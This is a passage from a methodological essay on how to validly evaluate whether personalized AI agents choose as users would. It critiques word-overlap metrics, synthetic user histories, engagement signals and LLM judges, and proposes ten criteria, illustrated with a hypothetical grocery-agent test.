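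The word-overlap measure, ROUGE-1, counts the words that two texts share. Suppose a journalist's real headline was "Why I stopped flying for work". A model that writes "Why I started flying for work" matches five of the six words and scores 0.83, despite reversing the meaning. "The case against business travel" is closer in meaning but scores zero. Most earlier research on personalized writing relies on comparisons with the user's own text, according to *Comparative Personalization for Multi-document Summarization* (2025). *Less Is Personal* (2026) still scores three of LaMP's writing tasks by word overlap, and LongLaMP extends the approach to whole emails, abstracts and reviews. To account for rewording, *MIRROR* (2026) has an LLM judge list the points and stylistic features of both texts and rate how well they match.

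All of these measures treat what the person wrote as the best answer. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can imitate her, but a match is weaker evidence that she would like the result. She may have written the headline in a hurry, or an editor may have written it for her, and nobody showed her the model's version beside her own.

### Behaviour that a model made up

A benchmark can appear to use real behaviour when it doesn't. *Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can plan a trip from a user's past clicks, favourites and bookings, without any stated preferences. It has 11,400 cases, each with about 40 past actions. The places, the travel requests and the list of 14 attributes on which users' preferences vary all come from a large Chinese travel platform.

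Cheng and colleagues combined those attributes into preference profiles, then had the language model Gemini 3 Flash play each user and write a plausible history of clicks and bookings. The score depends partly on whether the finished plan satisfies the profile, so the labels are third-person, like those in PrefEval or CUPID.

The invented histories are also cleaner than real ones. Simulated users sometimes click on places that don't suit them, but they never save or book one. Real travellers sometimes book hotels they don't much like because a friend chose them or everything else was full. A second model then scored every case, partly on how well the history reflected the preferences, and Cheng and colleagues kept only those with full marks. Even so, GPT-4.1 satisfied every requirement only 0.5% of the time on the most difficult cases, though the requirements also cover matters such as whether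 the plan is feasible.

### Rankings for individual users

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. Its operators combine the votes into one ranking of models. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed a separate ranking for each of 115 users who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 by one method and 0.04 by another. They conclude that the overall ranking misleads most users about which model would suit them.

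The first method, Elo, comes from chess. Every model starts with 1,000 points and gains or loses up to 32 with each vote. The second, Bradley-Terry, gives each model a strength *β* and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

*β*ₐ / (*β*ₐ + *β*ᵦ).

It then finds the strengths that make the user's votes most likely.

Both methods have little to work with. The users asked 59 questions on average, and there were 20 models. If each question produced one vote, each model appeared about six times per user. Suppose that everybody had exactly the same taste, and that the models' true chances of winning a vote had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Luck alone gives the share of wins in six votes a standard deviation of about 20 points. One user's results would then correlate with the true order at about

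15 / √(15² + 20²) = 0.6.

For a user with 25 votes, luck contributes about 32 points, and the correlation falls to 0.43. The 15 points are an assumption, but by this calculation, people with identical tastes could produce a figure close to the Elo result.

Elo ratings from the same votes clearly agreed with the overall ranking, so the small number of votes can't by itself explain the 0.04. The votes contain information about the ranking that Bradley-Terry evidently failed to recover. One likely reason is that the method is unreliable with so little data. If a model wins every vote it appears in, the fit keeps improving as its estimated strength rises, so no finite estimate is best. The same problem occurs in reverse if it loses every vote. With two or three votes per model, between a quarter and a half of evenly matched models would win or lose all of them.

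Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Bradley-Terry picks up individual tastes, while Elo smooths them towards the aggregate. But they calculate each user's Elo ratings from that user's votes alone, and every model starts with the same rating, so nothing pulls the ratings towards other users' rankings. The 0.04 is therefore poor evidence about how much tastes differ.

A better test would split each user's votes in half at random and rank the models from each half. If tastes are personal, the two rankings should agree with each other more than either agrees with a ranking from an equally small sample of other people's votes. Even then, users' rankings might differ because of the questions they asked rather than their tastes. One user asked mostly about history and government, and another about a wide range of subjects. These two could rank the models differently even if they would judge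 every answer the same way.

Gârbacea and colleagues also used each user's topics and writing style to predict how that user would rate the models. Their average error was 35% lower for Elo ratings and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry ratings than if they had predicted the average rating for everyone. This suggests some real differences between users, but the test covered only 18 people, and the researchers had chosen the design of their prediction models based on how well it worked for those same people.

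### Why more use can mean less value

Arena users vote deliberately, but most records on social media come from people who are scrolling. Platform companies usually treat engagement, such as clicking, liking and watching, as a sign of what users want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this could mislead even a company that only wants its users to be happy. They compare such a company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

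In their model, a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self views items one after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability *p*, she goes on to the next without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still wants more. Each item is worth *v* to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Every item also takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere.

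A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, and the second until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. On average, she views

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

items, and the session's net value to her reflective self is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. The first part then lasts five items and is worth 5. The company now makes its content more gripping without making it any better:

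| Chance that an item hooks her | Items viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Above 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

She keeps viewing more and getting less out of it. In the last row, a visit would leave her worse off, so her reflective self stops her from opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. Until then, the company's figures would have steadily improved.

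The company could also have reached eight items by making its content interesting for longer. With *q* at 0.875 and nothing to hook her, she again views eight items on average, but their net value is 8 instead of 2. The company can't tell from the average session length which change it has made.

The problem can arise even without an impulsive self. If content is less valuable but takes longer to tire of (*v* = 1.3, *q* = 0.9), she views ten items for a net value of 3, instead of five items for a net value of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a nearly ideal guide when no content is very gripping and all of it is about equally valuable, but a company can't tell from session lengths whether its content meets those conditions.

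They suggest other evidence a company could use. It can ask users how much time they meant to spend, or check whether people visit less often as their sessions grow longer. It can also insert a pause, after which people who still want to watch will continue and those who were only hooked are more likely to leave.

Kleinberg and colleagues say that they take the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. They assume this rather than prove it, and the fall in value in their model follows partly from that assumption. Whether real users resemble the person in the model is an empirical question.

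### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two kinds of evidence on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these posts in random order, without first seeing the ranked feed, and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

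Participants liked the ranked posts slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political posts less, by 0.18. Experiments inside Twitter had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so on politics, people's behavior conflicted with what they said they liked. Ranked posts were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Participants said these posts made them feel worse about that side.

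Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly 20 posts by their answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer posts from the other side. The feed also had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore expose them to more of what they already believe. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile posts avoided this.

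There were only 20 posts per person, and Twitter's ranking picked half of them, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to choose. The comparison with recent posts doesn't purely reflect free choice either, because the ranking influences which accounts people discover and follow.

Milli and colleagues found that, overall, users considered the ranking's choices slightly better than the latest posts. An evaluator who relied on engagement would have been roughly right about posts overall but wrong about political ones, which is a good reason to check labels separately for each kind of decision.

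### A feed for somebody else

The gap between what people say and what they do looks larger in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), but the study wasn't designed to measure its size. Americans aged 18 to 24 scrolled through eight posts in a mock feed for one minute and reacted as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts according to how much they wanted similar content in their ideal feed. The 20 people in the final sample gave more coins to posts from reliable sources, but they didn't engage more with reliable sources than with unreliable ones.

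The researchers wanted to interview people who showed a gap, so they excluded four who did not. Their numbers for each stage imply that 34 of 38 otherwise eligible people had one. But the test was easy to meet. People only had to engage with a low-quality post after giving that kind of content one coin or none, and an even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins. Someone could therefore be counted as having a gap after liking a post of a kind they had hardly rejected. They might also have clicked without recognizing the source as unreliable, since outside organizations rated the quality.

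In the interviews, participants arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for one of three fictional people. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top than a feed ranked by total engagement did, and most participants found their own feeds more satisfying. Four participants produced feeds closer to the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a social media company would, while the other two wanted reliable posts but didn't know which outlets were reliable.

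These feeds contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement feed, whereas using the Twitter users' answers removed posts from the other side. The studies differed in their materials and participants, and also in their task: the Twitter users said what they wanted to see themselves, while the young adults decided what somebody else ought to see. The researchers chose fictional readers partly so that participants would feel less pressure to make themselves look good. That may have worked, but it also makes the feeds evidence of what participants think is good for others, and people often recommend more balance to others than they choose for themselves.

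### Defaults, menus and prices

Even a careful purchase depends on what the seller offered and how. Suppose an evaluator has three of the traveller's past bookings (an invented case):

| Trip | Ticket in the log | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| March | Long | Medium had sold out |
| June | Long | Her employer's booking site had preselected the cheapest ticket |
| September | Medium | It cost only $60 more than Long that day |

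Her three bookings don't show what she would do when Medium costs its usual $150 more, which is what the agent has to decide. The March booking shows only that she preferred Long to Short or to staying at home. In June, she may have accepted the default without looking. The September booking shows that the shorter layover was worth at least $60 to her. An agent that just counts bookings will conclude that she prefers Long, by two to one.

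A default is easy to mistake for a preference because doing nothing looks the same as agreeing. With autoplay, for example, the next video starts unless the viewer stops it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest learning from autoplay's effect on viewing. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip probably appeals more to impulse. They also argue that a longer menu of suggestions may be more likely to include one that appeals to the impulsive self, so a wider choice doesn't always make the record more trustworthy.

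The order of a list also affects what people choose. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose among songs by unknown artists. When the researchers ranked the songs by earlier downloads, a few became hits, and the hits varied between groups that had started with the same songs. How much people liked a song when they couldn't see its popularity did not reliably predict its success. Someone who inferred listeners' taste from downloads would therefore have reached different conclusions depending on the group.

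Lerman points out that recommendation systems learn from behaviour they have influenced. If an agent keeps showing a traveller cheap flights, she will mostly book cheap flights, and her record will appear to confirm that the agent was right.

An evaluator can correct some of this distortion if the log includes every option shown, with the prices, order and default. The seller can also vary the order or the default at random for some users. If people's bookings change to match the default, they are weak evidence of which tickets people prefer. Neither check is possible if the log contains only the option each person chose.

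### Which evidence to believe

Records of behaviour have several advantages. They already exist, often for years and for millions of people, so using them costs little. A purchase avoids hypothetical bias because the buyer spends real money. Records also avoid a serious weakness of the written instructions in the lottery experiment, which depended on how well people could describe what they wanted.

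*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers people's motives from what they do on their computers, partly because people have difficulty putting those motives into words. The paper also warns against simply extending a pattern of past behavior. A student who keeps asking a chatbot to do her homework may want to learn the subject but be short of time. An agent that correctly predicts her next request will do more of her homework, which may not help her learn.

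Zhao and colleagues observed 12 people for at least four days and proposed actions an agent could take for them. Participants rated actions based on inferred motives as better at meeting their underlying needs than the alternative, and just as useful immediately. Even here, the researchers inferred motives from behaviour but used participants' own ratings to check those inferences.

What people say they want is not necessarily a better guide to their preferences than what they do, because people also report ideals that they don't live up to and might not enjoy if someone enforced them. Someone can put all ten coins on science reporting because she would like to be that sort of reader. If an agent then fills her feed with it and she stops reading, her answer was not obviously more accurate than her clicks. She gave up nothing by answering that way, and who was asking may have influenced her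 answer.

A person's survey answers and clicks can differ without either being wrong. She can want to read less about politics in general and still want to read a particular political article. A survey about her ideal feed measures her general preference, while her clicks record choices about particular articles, so a gap between them may come from that difference.

### When a log is good evidence

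Logs are most trustworthy when a person chooses deliberately, repeatedly and with their own money, and the evaluator can see what options they had. Grocery shopping often meets these conditions. If someone has bought the same coffee for two years while cheaper and more expensive brands were available, an agent that buys it again is probably right. Logs can also help check what people say about their preferences, for example when someone claims that only price matters but regularly buys more expensive brands.

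Viewing time and clicks in an endless feed are much weaker evidence of what a person prefers, because watching and clicking take almost no effort and the company has selected the content to attract them. They can still be the right labels for a test of prediction. A model that correctly predicts which video someone will watch next has done its task, even if she regrets watching it. But it is a mistake to report the same score as a measure of how well the model serves her.

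Some records contain a later correction. A shopper may return a jacket, cancel a subscription or delete an app, and each of these is better evidence of what they wanted than the original click. Corrections are incomplete, though, because many people keep a jacket they dislike to avoid the nuisance of returning it. Other entries, such as a gift, a purchase on a shared account or a hotel that an employer chose, don't reflect the person's own wishes.

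An evaluator who doubts a log doesn't have to discard it. Kleinberg and colleagues propose using a small survey to find out whether engagement and satisfaction rise together, and relying on the behavioural data where they do. An evaluator could likewise show users a sample of their logged choices and ask which they would make again. If they would repeat nearly all their train bookings but only half of their late-night purchases, she can use the bookings as labels and collect new choices to replace the purchases.

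## Criteria for a valid test of preference matching

An evaluator who combines logged purchases with new choices still has to show that the resulting score measures what she claims. Psychologists faced the same problem with traits such as anxiety that nobody can observe directly. They usually checked a new test against a criterion, an accepted measure of the trait. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) pointed out that the criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test, and argued that researchers have to investigate construct validity whenever no criterion is entirely adequate.

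The thermometer shows how a measure can replace the standard it was first checked against. People first judged temperature by touch, and they could trust a column of mercury only because it roughly agreed with touch. The column then proved more consistent than touch, since samples of the same material melted at almost the same reading. Physicists later explained why mercury expands with heat, and touch stopped being the standard. Preference labels are still at an early stage of this process. A traveller's booking, her survey answer and her verdict after the trip are all evidence of what she prefers, but none is good enough to be the final check on the others.

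The psychologist Samuel Messick held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways an interpretation can fail. The test may miss part of what it should measure, or the scores may also reflect something irrelevant. For example, a knowledge test that requires a lot of reading gives poor readers scores that are too low.

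In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied these ideas to computer systems. They treat validity as a matter of degree and say researchers should support it with several kinds of evidence. One of their examples is a type of model that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The models used the past cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need. Black patients had often had less access to care, so their costs understated their needs. Grocery receipts have a similar weakness as preference labels, because what people buy depends partly on what they can afford.

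Benchmark developers often neglect such checks. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since the reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers they reviewed twice.

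### Ten criteria

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for benchmarks in general. A test of preference matching needs more specific ones:

1. Name the target: an instruction, a choice, a considered judgement or later satisfaction.
2. Take labels from the person, or show on a sample that a substitute predicts them.
3. Attach consequences to the person's answers where possible.
4. Collect labels before the person sees the agent's pick.
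5. Repeat some items and report the ceiling.
6. Report the no-information baseline.
7. Keep disputed items and allow ties.
8. Weigh misses by what they cost the person.
9. Compare at least two kinds of label.
10. Check that the agent matched for the right reason.

The list as a whole is a new proposal, and nobody has tested whether benchmarks that meet it predict users' experience better than those that don't. The choice of four targets is also new in this form, as are the rules about collecting labels before the pick, allowing ties and weighting misses by severity. The rest adapts published advice. Psychologists recommend repeating questions, comparing methods and checking for irrelevant clues, and economists recommend giving people's choices real consequences. AI researchers have called for clear definitions, baselines, labels from real users and scores that preserve disagreement.

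### Choosing and collecting labels

As the five labels for one plane ticket showed, the same pick can pass or fail depending on what counts as the preference, so the evaluator has to name the target before collecting data. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) has a clear target, which is how satisfied users were with each reply. While planning things such as trips, gifts and recipes with an assistant, 90 people scored 6,474 of its replies from 1 to 5. A program that predicts these scores well can predict whether a user liked a reply about a trip, but not whether she would have chosen that trip. To check whether a definition is clear enough, the evaluator can write ten cases in which the possible targets conflict and have two colleagues independently use it to mark the correct answers. If they disagree, the definition needs more work.

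If someone else supplies the labels, the evaluator should check them against the person's own, not another outsider's. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that an LLM judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of comparisons, and concludes that the judge is a reliable proxy for human preferences. But the annotators were nine computer science graduate students who read a profile and decided which of two responses was more personalized and useful, so the 90% shows only that the judge could replace the students. When Balepur and colleagues compared judges with users' own satisfaction, no judge beat a rule that always gave the most common answer. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between poorly validated measures creates a false sense of security. For instance, two scores for the risk of reoffending will tend to agree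 if both treat arrests as crimes, even though police arrest some innocent people and miss many offenders.

A majority vote among outsiders can make labels look more reliable than they are. Zhang and colleagues used the majority view of three annotators to decide which facts about a user were relevant to a request, and reported good agreement between that majority and each annotator (a kappa above 0.7). Part of that agreement is automatic, because each annotator's vote counts towards the majority. Three annotators who chose between two labels by coin toss would each agree with their majority 75% of the time, a kappa of 0.5.

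A practical check is to collect people's own labels for 200 random decisions and measure how often the substitute agrees with them. If it agrees 80% of the time, the margin of error is between five and six percentage points either way, or more if many of the decisions come from the same people. The evaluator should compare that 80% with the score of a rule that ignores the individual, and check whether the substitute ranks competing agents as the people do.

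Attaching real consequences to people's choices helps prevent hypothetical bias and needn't cost much. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), 547 people each had a 10% chance of a bonus based on their choices between small lotteries. Bonuses averaged about $6.30, so the cost was roughly 63 cents per participant. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97, asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity, and promised to carry out the decision if they won. An evaluator who doubts that consequences matter in a given task can attach them to the answers of a randomly chosen half of participants. If the two halves of a large sample choose alike, hypothetical answers are probably good enough.

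Collecting labels before people see the agent's pick prevents the pick from influencing their answers. The evidence on the size of this influence is mixed. Chatbots led Zac and Gal's shoppers to spend more, but neither the AI nor the human advisers in the donation experiment changed how much people gave. An evaluator can measure the effect by showing the agent's pick to a random half of participants before they choose. If the agent matches 80% of choices in that half and 72% in the other, the eight-point difference comes from seeing the pick.

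### Baselines, ceilings and ties

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the room for personalization as the gap between the score of a model that ignores individuals and the consistency of people's own preferences. That gap can be small. In a collection of Reddit posts with paired summaries, the majority preference agreed with each of the five annotators who had judged the most pairs 81% to 87% of the time, so knowing an individual annotator could add little.

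A score can mislead without a baseline, even when the task is to find errors. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether LLM judges notice when a response uses too much or too little of what the assistant knows about the user. A program that always answers "too much" identifies 67.7% of the errors, but it also marks every good response as an error. Human annotators recognized 94.4% of the responses that used too little personal information, compared with 63.9% for the best LLM judge.

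The simplest baseline is to run the agent without any information about the user. A stricter one is to give it another user's information. If a grocery agent does as well with a stranger's receipts as with the user's own, it has learned only how people shop in general.

To estimate the ceiling, an evaluator can repeat about a quarter of the items a few days later, with the options in a different order. Changing the order can expose a habit of picking the first option, the kind of systematic error that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) classes as a problem of validity, not reliability. Dong and colleagues had no consistency figure for the Reddit annotators because the data lacked repeated judgments. They suggest that human consistency is probably no higher than 0.9, citing a guideline for questionnaires. However, that guideline uses Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to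 different questions agree, not how often people repeat their answer to the same question. Synthetic users are perfectly consistent by construction, so benchmarks that use them have a ceiling of 100%.

A personalization test needs items on which people disagree. Bean and colleagues recommend metrics that capture the variability of subjective labels instead of reducing them to a single answer. But too much disagreement is unrealistic, because real shopping includes many choices on which nearly everybody agrees. In P-SOUPS, one of the synthetic datasets that Dong and colleagues examined, the users disagree on practically every item because its creators gave them opposing preferences. An evaluator can test the effect of filtering out contested items by scoring the agent on all the items and then only on those where most people chose the same option. If the agent's lead over the baseline disappears,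 the filter has removed the items that required knowledge of the individual.

A test should let a shopper say that she doesn't mind which tinned tomatoes she gets. If the agent then gets credit for choosing either tin, the baseline must too, or the comparison will overstate how well informed the agent is.

### Comparing kinds of label

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) define reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring the same trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ways. A paid choice and a considered judgement a week later are fairly different methods, but two LLM judges with the same prompt are not. Campbell and Fiske also warn that scores reflect the method as well as the trait. In one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated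 at 0.63, which is implausibly high for the traits themselves. Raters' general impressions of a teacher probably influenced both ratings.

Scoring methods have a similar effect on AI benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing an LLM judge predicted similar rankings better than measuring the same concept did. When the analysis also separated multiple-choice questions from free responses scored by exact match, a shared concept did make a difference, but only half as much as a shared format.

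The problem could be worse in personalization, which Desai and colleagues didn't study. More than half of the personalization papers that Balepur and colleagues surveyed relied on an LLM judge, compared with 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed.

An evaluator can score several agents against two kinds of preference label and compare the rankings. If the rankings agree, her conclusion doesn't depend on which label she uses. If they differ, she should report both and say what each label is meant to measure. She can also rank the agents on an unrelated skill, such as arithmetic. If the two preference rankings resemble the arithmetic ranking more than they resemble each other, her test may be measuring general ability. These comparisons mean little with only three or four agents.

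### Matching for the right reason

Messick uses the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for clues that let people answer correctly without the ability a test is meant to measure. Such clues can also help an agent. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments. By coincidence, all of them practise family medicine. An assistant that has learned what she values will recommend any doctor who explains treatments well, while one that has learned the coincidence will recommend only family doctors, including those who don't explain treatments.

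The benchmark deliberately pairs values with writing styles in a user's past choices, then swaps the styles. A model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user, who might always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The model then predicts the user's choice after the researchers have made the harm-avoiding agent write informally and the fair agent write formally. If the model predicts that the user will choose the harm-avoiding agent, it has followed the value rather than the style.

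Nine models released in 2024 and 2025 followed the underlying value only 30% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling them to follow it raised the rate to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones. Newer models may do better.

However, the models weren't clearly wrong, because the past choices fit both explanations equally well and there is no real user to say which is right. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that follows the value. They also asked people to predict users' choices, and in 91% of 200 trials the participants picked the option that embodied the user's preferred value. But the researchers had told them what that value was, so the result doesn't show what people would infer from the past choices alone. The benchmark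 is therefore better evidence of what models base their predictions on than of how often they misjudge someone.

With real users, an evaluator can test whether an agent has learned a person's preferences or is relying on coincidences in their past choices. Suppose a shopper has always bought unsweetened oat milk in a green carton. The evaluator can offer her unsweetened oat milk in a blue carton and sweetened oat milk in a green one, and have the agent choose between the same two. If the agent's match rate falls sharply on items like this, it has probably been relying on coincidences.

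### A grocery agent

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator checks whether a grocery agent picks what shoppers would choose for themselves. She recruits 100 people who let the agent read six months of their receipts. Each person chooses between two products in 20 pairs, such as two yoghurts or two coffees, without seeing the agent's picks. She gives each person $15 to spend, carries out one of their choices, selected at random, and lets them keep the change. A week later, each person repeats five of the pairs.

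| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Match rate of an agent with no information about the shopper | 60% |
| Match rate of the agent with the shopper's receipts | 72% |
| Shoppers' agreement with their own earlier choices | 73% |
| Ceiling, if mistakes are equally likely on every pair | 84% |

The receipts added 12 points to the baseline, and perfect knowledge of every shopper would have added 24. The agent therefore achieved

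(72 − 60) / (84 − 60) = 50%

of the possible gain.

That 50% is uncertain because the ceiling comes from only 500 repeated choices. If those choices are independent, the ceiling is between about 81% and 87%, and the agent achieved between 45% and 57% of the possible gain. The assumption about mistakes matters more. If shoppers are entirely consistent on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the ceiling is only 73%, and the agent gained 12 of the 13 available points. The evaluator should report both ceilings unless she can repeat the questions often enough to choose between them.

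She also wants to know how much the misses matter. For each pair, she asks how much cheaper the rejected product would have to be for the shopper to take it instead, using a price list so that the answer has consequences. This amount is the loss if the agent buys the rejected product. Suppose a small miss, such as another brand of tomatoes, costs a shopper 30 cents, and a large one, such as coffee she won't drink, costs her $4. For every 100 decisions, three agents might do as follows:

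| | No information | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 60 | 72 | 72 |
| Small misses | 37 | 28 | 20 |
| Large misses | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Total loss | $23.10 | $8.40 | $38.00 |

Agents A and B have the same match rate, but B's mistakes cost shoppers more than four times as much. B's mistakes also cost shoppers more than those of the agent that has no information about them, even though B's match rate is 12 percentage points higher. An evaluator who reported only match rates would recommend B over the uninformed agent.

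When losses are measured in dollars, wealthier shoppers may name larger amounts for the same annoyance, so an average would give their preferences more weight. Dividing each loss by the shopper's usual weekly spending reduces this effect. Some mistakes, such as buying peanuts for someone with a severe allergy, have no sensible price, and the evaluator should count them separately.

### Four studies against the criteria

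The table applies the criteria to one benchmark or study for each main source of labels.

| Criterion | PrefEval (labels written by a model) | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (users' own judgements) | Ellis and Huang (paid choices) | LaMP (existing records) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named target | A preference stated earlier | The answer the user would rather receive | The user's choices between new lotteries | What the user wrote or chose |
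| Labels from the person | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consequences | No | No | Yes, but small | Partly: real acts, though many cost nothing |
| Labels before the pick | Yes | Yes, for the methods that predict users' choices | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats and ceiling | Not applicable, as the users are invented | Repeats, but no ceiling | No | No |
| Baseline | Partly: selects items that uninformed models fail | Partly: a version that ignores the use of memory | Yes | Yes |
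| Disputed items and ties | No | Records ties but leaves them out when testing predictions | Disputed items, but no ties | Disputed items, but no ties |
| Cost of misses | No | Partly: "slightly" or "much" better | No | Only for star ratings |
| Two kinds of label | No | No | No | No |
| Right reason | Partly: checks whether the answer mentions the preference | Partly: shows which features the model relies on | No | No |

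None of the four studies compared two kinds of label. Ellis and Huang collected both instructions and choices, but scored the agents only against the choices. The Twitter study by Milli and colleagues came closer by comparing what users said they wanted with Twitter's largely engagement-based ranking.

The number of criteria a study meets is a poor measure of its quality, because studies support different claims, and different claims require different criteria. PrefEval meets few of the criteria, but few are necessary for testing whether a chatbot takes account of an earlier remark. A developer who used its scores to predict customers' satisfaction would need the test to meet most of the others too.

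### Cost, privacy and unsettled preferences

Meeting all ten criteria would be too expensive for routine testing, but a developer can meet them occasionally on a small sample and use the results to check a cheaper method. For example, the grocery company could run its test with 100 shoppers twice a year and use an LLM judge every week. If the judge's ranking of agents no longer matches the shoppers' choices, the company should stop relying on the weekly scores. Bean and colleagues note that smaller, well-designed datasets can be more valid than larger ones and need less computation.

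Testing on real users raises privacy concerns, but researchers don't always need to see personal records. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 800 people to paste questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and copy the answers into a survey, which provided personalized answers without collecting anyone's chat history. Testing this way is also useful because the answers can differ from those of models with no user information. Tesla appeared in 93% of those models' answers about which companies to recommend, but in only 35% of answers from people's own accounts. Some of this difference may come from how OpenAI and Google set up their apps rather than from information about each user.

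A grocery evaluator could likewise let shoppers run the agent at home and send back only the agent's picks and their own choices. The evaluator could also use invented profiles, which produced answers at least as varied as those from real accounts in Wang and colleagues' study. But variety doesn't show that the answers suited anyone, so invented profiles are better for development than for a final test.

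Some outcomes are impossible or too expensive to provide. In the risk study, people chose between small lotteries because the stakes in the large ones were impractical to pay. An evaluator can likewise pay for a smaller decision of the same kind, such as a weekend trip instead of a move abroad. She can also change the target to a considered judgement and limit her claim accordingly. Messick argues that no single form of evidence is indispensable, but that an evaluator who lacks one needs a compelling argument from the rest.

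People with no settled preference are harder to evaluate, because the agent may have nothing to match. The evaluator can check for this by asking about the same pair in two or three ways, for example by sorting the products by price and then by rating. If the answer changes, she should report the item separately instead of forcing a label onto it or dropping it. For such items, she could test whether the agent shows the shopper both products and explains the difference, since a confident purchase would be a guess.

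### Which criteria a claim requires

An evaluator can relax some criteria if she makes a narrower claim, but she always needs to name the target, because otherwise nobody can tell what a score means.

| Claim about the agent | Criteria she can relax | Criteria she still needs |
|---|---|---|
| It follows clear instructions | First-person labels, consequences, repeats | A baseline, and a check that it isn't succeeding by chance |
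| It remembers what users have said | First-person labels, consequences, the cost of misses | A baseline, and evidence that it used the remark |
| It predicts what people will do | The cost of misses, a second kind of label | Labels that its picks didn't influence, a baseline and a ceiling |
| It matches people more often than another agent does | The ceiling, which is the same for both | The same people and menus for both agents, and a second kind of label |
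| It chooses as this person would | The check on reasons, if future choices will closely resemble the tested ones | First-person labels, consequences, a baseline and a ceiling |
| It can spend this person's money without asking | None, unless other evidence makes up for the gap | All of them, above all the cost of misses |
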